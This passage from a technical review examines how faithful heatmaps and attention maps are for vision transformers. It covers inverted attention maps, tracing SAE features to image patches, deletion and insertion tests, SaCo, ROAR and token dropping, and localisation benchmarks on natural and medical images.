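| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | – |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

Patch tokens can carry information about the object even when the score is near zero. In CLIP-B/16, the average score separates object from background in nearly every photograph, but the background has the higher score. Someone who knew this could reverse the map, but finding it out requires known outlines to check the map against. The measure also ignores the size of the gap, so a photograph counts the same whether the object scores slightly or much higher than the background.

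DeiT-B and DeiT-S are two sizes of the same kind of classifier but fall at opposite ends of the scale, so the contrast is not simply between classifiers and CLIP. The type of loss does not fully explain CLIP's result, because a similar model that Schaffer and colleagues trained with a different image-text loss scored 22.5%, which is still inverted. DeiT-S scored 1.3% when they used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so longer vectors on the background do not explain the inverted classifiers. Registers raised A in the giant DINOv2 and lowered it in the large one.

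Small experiments with artificial images suggest that whether a model's maps are aligned or inverted depends partly on chance. Schaffer and colleagues trained 12-layer ViTs on images of random noise with a small object placed somewhere in each. In classifiers, faint objects tended to produce aligned maps, and objects that varied more strongly than the background tended to produce inverted ones. In one configuration of the image-text task, three runs that differed only in their random starting point produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one in between.

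### Why an optimal model can have an inverted map

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that the same optimal classifier can have an aligned or an inverted map. Their toy image is a row of N numbers, one of which is the object while the rest are background noise. Each number n provides some evidence Eₙ for a given class, which is larger the better the number fits that class rather than the background. Because the object could be anywhere, the best possible score for the class is

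log(E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) + β

where β is a constant for the class. A single attention head can compute this sum in many ways. Let each patch token store Eₙ/s for some number s, and let the class token start at zero. The head attends equally to all N + 1 tokens and multiplies what it takes from them by (N + 1)s. The factors cancel, so every token receives the same sum of the evidence. The residual connection then adds each patch token's own stored value, and the output layer takes the logarithm.

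Suppose there are three patches, in which the object's evidence is 6 and each background patch's evidence is 1.

| Value before the logarithm | s = 1 | s = −1 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Object token | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 + 0.06 = 8.06 |
| Each background token | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 + 0.01 = 8.01 |

The class token is the same in all three models, so their predictions and loss are identical. But the decoded map is aligned when s is 1, inverted when s is −1 and almost flat when s is 100. The theorem covers every positive s and every s of −1 or less. It excludes values between −1 and 0 because a patch token could then end up with a negative total, which has no logarithm.

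High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a decoded map is aligned, and an inverted map is not necessarily a defect in the model. The proof does not predict which kind of map a real network will have. It covers one layer and one-dimensional images, and it requires more dimensions per token than there are classes, which many real ViTs don't have.

The result also does not extend to every kind of map. In the example, the object contributes 6 to the class token in all three models, because the value matrix undoes the token's scale and sign. Multiplying attention weights by transformed values would therefore identify the object each time. Erasing the object from the image would also change the class score by the same amount in all three, since they compute the same function. The attention map would be uniform, so it would not identify the object. Schaffer and colleagues leave gradient-based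 methods in real networks to future work.

### Tracing an SAE feature to the patches that drive it

Researchers often name an SAE feature by looking at the patches where it is most active, which again assumes that activity at a patch is about that patch. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, instead ask which parts of the image produced the activity. Their method, CaFE, has three steps:

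1. Choose a feature and the token at which it is most active.
2. Start from that activation and pass relevance backwards through the SAE encoder and the transformer, much as Chefer and colleagues did from a class score.
3. Add up the relevance that arrives at each image patch. The resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field for that image.

In one photograph, a feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. Its effective receptive field pointed to spilled pills elsewhere, and the feature became active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might wrongly conclude that the feature responds to floors.

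A backward pass is only a calculation about one run of the network, so Han and colleagues checked it with an insertion test, one of a family of tests that alter the image. They started from a blank image, added the original patches in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activity returned. In the layers they tested, the activity returned faster when they ordered patches by the feature's effective receptive field than by its activation. Using the receptive field helped modestly even for features that were active in the right place.

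To estimate how common displaced features are, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features at each layer of a CLIP model and marked those whose most active patches did not match their receptive fields. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true share at that layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Han and colleagues counted by hand and describe the judgement as subjective.

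A feature can still have a sensible name when it activates at patches that don't show what it responds to. A feature named "despair" may respond consistently to scenes of despair, in which case the claim about what it responds to is correct and only the location is misleading.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measure a related property automatically. They take two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch, so that most patches contain exactly the same pixels in slightly different surroundings. For each SAE feature, they compute how far activity would have to move across the shared patches to turn one crop's activity map into the other's, and average this distance over the five images on which the feature is most active. Activity should stay on the same patches if the feature follows local content, but may jump to others if it depends on the wider context.

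Ro and colleagues found that 4,881 of 32,768 features in CLIP-L/14, or 15%, exceeded the threshold for instability. In two other CLIP models, 29% and 32% of the features were unstable. The 15% is probably close to 14% by coincidence, because Ro and colleagues measured whether activity moves, not which patches cause it, and they set a separate threshold for each model by looking at the distribution of scores.

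The unstable features were also far more active on high-norm tokens than on ordinary ones, which suggests that some displaced activity and the bright spots in attention maps have a common source. When Ro and colleagues removed the unstable features from CLIP-L/14's patch tokens, a linear classifier's score for labeling image regions fell only from 26.7 to 26.4 on a standard overlap measure. Removing the stable features cut it to 13.9. This fits the idea that stable features carry the local information, but the comparison is uneven because the stable group contains almost six times as many features.

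## Testing a heatmap by changing the image

The insertion test that Han and colleagues ran on SAE features belongs to a family of tests developed for attribution maps. If the bright patches of a map mattered to a prediction, hiding them should change the prediction more than hiding the dark ones. Each test measures some version of that difference, so they are all relevant to region claims. Their results often differ because they hide different amounts of the image at a time and replace the hidden pixels with different things.

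### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two widely used tests, deletion and insertion. They are an alternative to comparing heatmaps with boxes that people draw around objects, because a match with those boxes does not show what the model used.

Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by their score in the map.
2. Hide the highest-ranked few, run the model again and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
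3. Hide the next few as well, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of the image hidden, and compute the area under the curve.

A good map makes the probability fall early, so a small area is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the probability rise early and a large area is better.

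Suppose an image has four regions and the model gives its class a probability of 0.9. When the regions are hidden one at a time in the order map A ranks them, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under this curve is the average height of its four segments, (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10)/4 = 0.30. Map B ranks the regions in the opposite order, so its probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and its area is 0.70. Map A is better by this measure because its area is smaller.

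If both tests use the same fill, inserting regions in A's order produces the same images as deleting them in B's order, but in reverse, so A's insertion area is also 0.70. Insertion is then the same test as hiding the least important regions first. Chefer and colleagues used this pair of orders, measuring accuracy instead of probability.

Papers do not name these tests consistently. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests maps for ViT-B/16, uses probability to score deletion and insertion, and accuracy to score removal with the most important or the least important parts removed first. It also reports the difference within each pair. In *DAVE* (2026), "pixel deletion" means removing the least important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Readers who compare deletion scores from two papers need to check the removal order first.

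The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour rather than blurring, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because a sharp-edged shape on a plain canvas can itself affect the classification. An oval piece of a photograph, for example, may look like a balloon.

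According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion starts close to the original image and tends to favour sharply concentrated maps, while insertion starts far from it and tends to favour maps that spread their scores over secondary details. The paper prefers deletion for this reason.

### How attention maps score

An area means little without the area for a random map to compare it with. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) includes a random map in its tests of maps for a ViT-Base on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The last column of the table shows the results of a correlation test that uses the values in the maps as well as their order.

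| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | – |
| Last layer's attention | 0.793 | 0.962 | 0.694 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.938 | 0.704 |
| Relevance method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.779 | 0.967 | 0.705 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients under added noise) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.700 |

The last layer's attention did about as well as the relevance method and clearly better than rollout. Chefer and colleagues, however, found rollout ahead of the last layer's attention on ImageNet. The two experiments used different images and different ways of hiding patches, so neither ranking will necessarily hold for a new model. On X-rays, Covert and colleagues also found the last layer's attention ahead of rollout, with deletion areas of 0.592 and 0.692, compared with 0.847 for a random map.

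Insertion scores barely differ between the heatmaps on ImageNette. Even a random order scores 0.951, presumably because a few patches are enough to tell ten classes apart. An insertion score of 0.96 is therefore only slightly better than random.

One remedy is to subtract the random map's score on each image. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) does this in a study of ViTs with most of their weights removed, and its results depend heavily on the choice of scale. In pruned models that had recovered by distillation (training to imitate another model), the gain over a random map on the insertion test was higher than in the original, by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. When the researchers instead divided each insertion area by the model's confidence on the whole image, the scores went down.

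### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the patches. A map that scores two patches 10 and 1 gets the same result as one that scores them 10 and 9. The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, also tests the values. For a set S of patches, one computes two numbers:

a(S) = the sum of the map's scores over the patches in S

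d(S) = f(x) − f(x with the patches in S replaced by a baseline)

Here f is the model's output for the class. Bhatt and colleagues draw many random sets of one fixed size and compute the correlation between a and d across them. A correlation of 1 means the model's output falls in proportion to the total score of the hidden parts. The baseline might be the average of the training data or an input for which the output is close to zero, and this choice affects the result.

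Fixing the size of the sets matters. Covert and colleagues computed the correlation over sets of all sizes, and nearly every map scored about 0.70. VarGrad scored 0.700, although its deletion score was almost the same as a random map's. The maps probably scored this well because they contain no negative scores. Hiding more patches then raises a(S) whatever the map looks like, and it usually also lowers the model's output. Even a map with the same positive score everywhere would probably do well.

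Results for classes absent from the photograph support this explanation. Hiding patches tends to raise the probability of a wrong class, and for those classes the same maps had correlations of about −0.68. Covert and colleagues also report a version that avoids the problem by computing the correlation separately for each set size.

### The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient

A deletion test hides the heatmap's darkest patches last, so it never measures what a dark patch does in an otherwise intact image. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which compares groups of pixels one at a time.

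The method sorts the pixels by their score in the map, or salience, and divides them into K groups of equal size. It replaces each group alone with the image's mean value, restores it before moving on to the next, and records how far the probability of the predicted class drops. It then goes through all pairs of groups. If the group with the higher salience caused at least as large a drop, the difference in salience counts in the map's favour. If it caused a smaller drop, the difference counts against the map. The coefficient is

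SaCo = (differences in favour − differences against) / (sum of all differences)

and lies between −1 and 1. Suppose there are three groups with salience 6, 3 and 1, and that hiding them lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05.

| Pair of groups (salience) | Drops in probability | Difference in salience | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 5 | +5 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.30 and 0.05 | 2 | +2 |
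| 6 and 3 | 0.20 and 0.30 | 3 | −3 |

The score is (5 + 2 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If the map had given the first two groups almost the same salience, 6 and 5.9, the mistake would have subtracted only 0.1 from the numerator, and the score would have been (5 + 4.9 − 0.1)/10 = 0.98. The penalty for ranking two groups in the wrong order is thus proportional to the difference in their salience. SaCo uses only the order of the drops, so a drop of 0.201 in place of 0.30 would have given the same 0.4.

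Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, with images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Two use gradients, four pass relevance backwards through the network, and four start from attention. Random maps scored close to zero on all three datasets, as they should, since a random map is equally likely to be right or wrong about any pair. But on four older measures that hide pixels cumulatively, random maps sometimes matched or beat established methods, including the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues.

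In one example, Wu and colleagues hid the top 30% of pixels in a photograph of a linnet, ranking the pixels by the relevance map, raw attention or a random map. The model's confidence fell by more than 0.9 in all three cases, so the rest of the curve could not be used to distinguish the maps.

Wu and colleagues added two components, separately and together, to find out what makes an attention-based map more faithful. The scores are averages over the three models on ImageNet.

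| Map | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.18 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.25 |
| Last layer's attention with gradients | 0.38 |
| Attention combined across layers, with gradients | 0.46 |

Gradients roughly doubled the score and combining layers raised it by less, but even the best map's score was far from 1. The gain from gradients fits the earlier point that attention weights omit the transformed values and the class, since gradients add information about both.

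The results also depend on K, which was 10 in these tests. With 5 groups, raw attention scored 0.320 and ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients, scored 0.318. With 20 groups, raw attention fell to 0.141 while ATTCAT scored 0.362, almost as high as the best method. A single SaCo score is therefore weak evidence that one map is better than another unless their order stays the same for several values of K.

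SaCo can also underestimate the importance of repeated evidence, a problem that cumulative tests share only in part. Suppose the mug that CLIP classifies as a piano carries the word "piano" on two separate labels. If the labels fall into different groups, hiding one group leaves the other label visible, so neither group appears to matter much. Deletion is cumulative, so it eventually hides both labels.

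### When the tests disagree

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, ranked first on three of the older measures. It ranked last on the fourth, which hides the least important pixels first.

Such reversals need not come from noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria concern a selected region R:

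sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), where lower is better

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R), where higher is better

Here s is the model's score for its answer. The third, infidelity, is the average squared error when the map's values are used to predict how the score changes under small or large edits. On the mug with two labels, a map that highlights one label does well on sufficiency, because that label alone is enough to produce the answer "piano", but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other label remains when the highlighted one is removed.

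Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is one requirement that leaves open which altered images to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. Anyone who uses a test should be able to justify these choices for their purpose. The wording of a claim about a region often settles which altered images to compare. For example, "CLIP would not have answered 'piano' without this label" is a claim about removing the label, so a high insertion score does not support it.

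### Whether a patch helps or hurts the prediction

As the example of patches A and B showed, an attention map looks the same whether its brightest patch raises or lowers the class score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, built a test around this weakness. It takes the word or image region with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and computes

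ΔC = confidence before removal − confidence after removal

If the score is positive, the model's confidence should fall (a positive ΔC) because it has lost something that helped, and if the score is negative, its confidence should rise. The test counts a violation whenever the score and ΔC have different signs. In one example, a model answered "donut" to a question about what a girl was eating, and removing the regions with the most attention raised its confidence by 0.12.

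Liu and colleagues ran the test on text classifiers and models that answer questions about images, not on plain ViT classifiers. They averaged over three ways of removing a word or region. To separate the gradient's sign from its size, they multiplied the attention weight by the sign alone, by the size alone, and by the whole gradient.

| Score for each word or region | Violations on Yelp reviews | Violations on news topics | Violations on questions about images |
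|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The size of the gradient helps even without its sign, probably because it moves the top score to a region that has a real effect. How bad a 40% failure rate is depends on how often a randomly chosen region would fail, which would be half the time if helpful and harmful regions were equally common.

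Liu and colleagues also found that the older faithfulness measures gave similar scores to explanations that passed the test and those that failed it. Those measures average over many words or regions, so a wrong sign on the most prominent one barely affects the score.

Many methods for ViTs, including those of Chefer and colleagues, set negative values to zero. *What Helps---and What Hurts* keeps them. For each head, it multiplies a patch's attention weight by the product of the patch's transformed value and the gradient of the class score, and sums the results over the heads and the last two thirds of the layers. Each term in the sum is close to the contribution αᵢ(w · W zᵢ), but uses a local gradient instead of a fixed class direction. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse.

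The removal scores are weaker evidence for the negative half of these maps than for the positive half. On photographs with objects of two classes, nearly all of the method's lead over its closest rival came from hiding the highest-scoring patches first, which gave areas of 0.469 for the method and 0.501 for the rival. Hiding the lowest-scoring patches first, which for this method are the negative ones, gave 0.931 and 0.928. The paper defines "suppressive" by the effect of a very small change, not by the effect of removing the patch. Hiding the most negative patch and checking whether the class score rises would directly test whether the patch's presence lowers the score.

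### The problem with hiding patches

All of these tests assume that the model's output changes because the model has lost information. But a photograph covered in grey squares is unlike anything in ordinary training data, and the squares may cause the change. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task survived, but the original network could not use it.

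Jain, Salman and colleagues found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that the errors follow a pattern. A ResNet-50 tended to predict "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton" when patches were blacked out, so it was apparently classifying the mask. Researchers have proposed three main responses to this problem.

#### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring pixels with a constant, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images, and measures that model's accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better heatmap.

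They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as the most important. Removing features in that order without retraining quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When the model was retrained after each removal, its accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

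ROAR, however, measures whether the information is still in the images, whereas a claim about a region concerns what the original model used. If two regions contain the same information and the original model relied on only one, the new model can learn to use the other.

The new model can also learn from the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that ROAR favours blurry maps. Blurring a map without using the model cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was 71% accurate when random pixels covering half of the image were removed, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such problems, had the same bias, and blurring improved its score in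 78 of 81 comparisons. These experiments used ResNets.

Covert and colleagues found a related problem in ViTs. Several other methods beat theirs under retraining, probably because the position and shape of the missing patches revealed the object. When they retrained without position information, accuracy fell fastest with their method for small numbers of deleted patches.

#### Dropping tokens

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but attention works on any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore cut the image into patches, added the position vectors, and then left out the tokens for the patches they wanted to remove. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same approach and gives examples that ViTs still classify correctly but a ResNet-50 does not.

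Jain and colleagues tested whether this makes removal tests more informative. They used LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on many randomly masked copies of an image. For a ResNet-50 and a small ViT, they compared four maps: the network's own, one from a network of the same design with a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. They then removed the top-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet-50, all four maps changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the random map from the others. On the ViT with dropped tokens, the network's own map changed predictions most often, followed by the map from the network with a different random start. The other two had little effect.

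It is less clear whether a standard ViT copes with any number of missing tokens. Jain and colleagues retrained their ViT with half of the patches missing and found that its behaviour hardly changed, so they consider retraining unnecessary. Covert and colleagues measured how far a ViT-Base's predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image when patches were removed. With fewer than 25% of the patches missing, most ways of removing them kept the probabilities close to the originals. With more missing, the probabilities moved further away in models without special training, even when their attention ignored the missing patches, which has much the same effect as dropping them.

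The different measures do not fully explain the disagreement, because Covert and colleagues report similar results for accuracy. The studies also used different model sizes and datasets. For now, it seems safest to trust token dropping when most of the image remains. A deletion curve continues until the image is empty, so much of the area under it comes from the disputed range.

#### Training the model to accept missing patches

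Covert and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on images with a random number of patches missing, so that its output g would stay close to the original model's output f on the whole image. The best possible result of this training is

g(visible patches) = the average of f over all images that contain those patches

This gives "removing a patch" a precise meaning: the model should make the prediction that is reasonable for someone who has not seen the patch. The fine-tuned models' predictions stayed closest to the full-image predictions at every level of removal.

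The same models made it possible to compute Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The Shapley value of patch i is the average change in the class score when that patch is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the patches. Suppose CLIP's score for "piano" is 0.1 with neither label visible, 0.8 with either one and 0.9 with both. Removing one label from the full image lowers the score by only 0.1, because the other label is still there. But the label added first raises the score by 0.7 and the one added second raises it by 0.1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4, which reflects its effect despite the redundancy. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

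With 196 patches, there are far too many orders to try. Covert and colleagues trained a second ViT, ViT Shapley, to predict the values in one pass, and it was as accurate as a standard sampling method that runs the model about 120,000 times per image. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley had a deletion area of 0.691, compared with 0.779 for the relevance method and 0.793 for the last layer's attention. It should have some advantage on this test, because it learns from the effects of removing patches, which the test also measures. It also came first when a separately trained model did the scoring, so the result is not specific to one network.

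The three replies suit different purposes:

| Reply | How well it works for ViTs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after removal (ROAR) | Poorly for claims about one trained model, since new models can use the mask and other regions | Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each altered version |
| Dropping tokens | Well when most patches remain; evidence conflicts when few do | No training, but it removes only whole patches |
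| Fine-tuning on missing patches | Well at all levels of removal on the datasets tested | 50 rounds through the training data, and the tested model is an imitation of the original |
| ViT Shapley, in addition to fine-tuning | Best deletion and insertion scores in its authors' tests | A further 19 to 60 hours on a machine with two GPUs for each dataset |

For a claim about an existing ViT, a sensible first choice is to drop a few tokens at a time and compare the effect with that of dropping the same number at random. SaCo could be run this way, although Wu and colleagues replaced pixels with the image's mean.

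### From regions to components

If the attention map of one CLIP head scores well on deletion and SaCo, that does not show that the head reads the label on the mug. The scores are calculated from a ranking of patches and the model's outputs for altered photographs, without using the head itself. Any other map with the same ranking would get the same deletion score. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a map made from one ViT did fairly well when tested on a different ViT.

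Removing the label's tokens, like painting over the word on the mug, can show that the label mattered, but not which head carried the information or what that head responds to.

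## Comparing heatmaps with object outlines and planted answers

Deletion and insertion score a heatmap by how the model responds to altered images. Other tests compare the heatmap with a region chosen beforehand, usually a box or outline drawn by a person around the object. This avoids the problem with grey squares, since no part of the image is hidden. In a smaller group of tests, researchers build the images or train the model themselves, so they know more about what the model uses.

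### Three localisation scores

The pointing game takes the highest-scoring pixel of each map and counts a hit if it lies inside the marked region. The score is the share of images with a hit. The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map:

energy score = sum of the map inside the region / sum of the map over the whole image

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two areas overlap. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) keeps the top 5% of the map's pixels, draws the smallest box around them, and compares that box with the marked box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

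Suppose an image has 100 patches and the marked box covers 20 of them. The map's brightest patch lies inside the box, so it counts as a hit. The patches in the box hold 40% of the map's total, so the energy score is 0.40. The box around the map's brightest patches covers 12 patches, 8 of them inside the marked box, so the IoU is 8/(12 + 20 − 8) = 0.33. A random map would score a hit on 20% of such images and have an average energy score of 0.20. If the marked box covered 60 patches, the random map's scores would rise to 60% and 0.60, so a localisation score is hard to interpret without the size of the region.

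### Why a faithful map can fail

Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the water and score close to zero against an outline of the ship, while a method that ignores the classifier and just finds objects would score close to one. A high score therefore shows that the heatmap is plausible, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the model relied on the object.

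A low score is just as ambiguous. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an unexpected heatmap may come from a faulty method or from a model that uses the wrong cue, and that one cannot tell which by looking at the map. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) reports both pointing games but treats them only as measures of localisation, because detectors may use regions outside the box.

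Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. They trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays and compared its Grad-CAM heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score, then sums the channels. The hit rate for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was 0.11. They then fine-tuned two copies of the network, one with a loss that pushed the heatmaps into the outlines and one with a loss that pushed them out. Their hit rates were 0.58 and 0.03, but all three networks classified about equally well (areas under the ROC curve of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83).

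The heatmap method was the same each time, so the hit rate cannot depend on the method alone. Whether fine-tuning changed what the networks relied on or mainly changed the gradients that Grad-CAM uses is less clear. Baniecki and colleagues also fine-tuned ViTs in both directions. With three gradient-based methods, the share of the map inside the outlines differed by 8 to 10 percentage points between the two versions of a ViT-Base pretrained on medical images.

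### A benchmark across eight networks

The broadest recent comparison is *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026). It applies 13 heatmap methods to eight networks: a ResNet-50, a standard ViT-B/16 and six newer transformers that replace or restrict ordinary attention. All eight classified the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines.

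Nishankar and colleagues used the smallest box around each outline for the pointing game and the outline itself for the energy version. They also measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, AttnLRP passes relevance backwards with special rules for attention, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives.

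| Map | Peak inside the box | Share of the map inside the outline | Change under small edits (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |

A random point lands in the box 61% of the time because the objects are large and mostly central. Rollout's peak landed there barely more often. Rollout was also the most stable method on this network, but its maps are nearly flat, and a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable. Stability is therefore useful only in a map that also passes some other test.

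Grad-CAM's scores of 0.93 and 0.56 aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of peaks that fall inside a box and the second is the share of the map that lies inside an outline. The second is stronger relative to chance, at about three times the random score compared with one and a half times for the first. The outlines also show that 44% of Grad-CAM's map lies off the object, which the box score doesn't show. The box score depends on a single pixel, and Grad-CAM++'s peak missed the box more often than a random point would, although its map as a whole favoured the object. All these scores use absolute values, so a patch that counts against the class adds to the map just like one that counts for it.

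Whether rollout's small lead over chance is meaningful depends on the number of images. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on a hit rate of 0.64 is about 3 percentage points either way. A follow-up paper, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), reports the same hit rates for rollout and Grad-CAM on this network but lists 100 images for the full comparison. The sampling error would then be about 9 points, and rollout's result would be indistinguishable from chance. *HiLRP* also reports a hit rate of 0.48 for rollout on DeiT-B, another standard ViT.

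As a control, the follow-up also tested a fixed bright spot in the centre of the frame, drawn without using the image or the model. It had the highest IoU and average precision of anything tested, which makes many localisation scores less impressive. Maps can also localise well when the calculation behind them has failed. When the researchers extended AttnLRP to newer transformers without rules for all their operations, the relevance reaching the input of EfficientViT-B2 summed to zero instead of the class score, but the map's peak still fell inside the box 93% of the time.

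#### Whether rankings carry over

A heatmap method that does well on one network may do poorly on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked heatmap methods by hit rate on each backbone and found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between backbones, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1, and shuffled rankings would give about zero. Grad-CAM hit the box on every image with three of the backbones, but on EfficientViT-B2 its hit rate was 0.55, below that of a random point.

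The benchmark does not isolate the reason for such differences, because the networks vary in size (from about 9 to 88 million parameters) as well as architecture. Nishankar and colleagues draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures. They also used a single random seed, which matters for methods and measures that involve random noise. The software can also change the results. Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 in a second implementation instead of 1.94.

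#### The null result for faithfulness correlation

The benchmark also includes the faithfulness correlation, computed over random sets of pixels. Average scores for the different methods and backbones ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2 around their average. A statistical test across the eight backbones found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57).

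This is weak evidence that all the maps are equally unfaithful, because the test changed only 224 input values at a time, less than half a percent of the image. Covert and colleagues removed whole patches and found that ViTs tolerate these much larger gaps, so the output here probably changed too little for any map to predict the change. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration, which uses the default set size of a popular software package and 20 sets per image instead of the default 100. Researchers should check that the edits change the output at all before using the correlation to compare maps.

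### Attention maps and marked regions in medical images

Medical images suit tests that use marked regions, since experts can say where the disease is. Chung and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 models on four kinds of medical image and asked medical experts to draw boxes on 50 diseased images of each kind. They compared the last layer's attention with Grad-CAM and the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. Each model started from random weights or from pretraining on ordinary photographs with labels, DINO (which learns by comparing views of the same image) or MAE (which learns by filling in hidden patches).

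The table gives the hit rate for attention first and for the relevance method second.

| Images | Random start | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 0.96 / 0.54 | 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Breast tumours | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
| Bone abnormalities | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.68 |

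Attention had a higher hit rate than the relevance method in 10 of the 16 cases and tied in two, but the relevance method had a higher IoU for all 12 pretrained models. One likely reason is that attention maps often have stray bright patches, and a single one can greatly enlarge the box around a map's top pixels without moving its peak. Grad-CAM usually did worse than both, although it did well on ImageNet-S. Many of the gaps between attention and the relevance method are small, given that one image changes a hit rate by 0.02.

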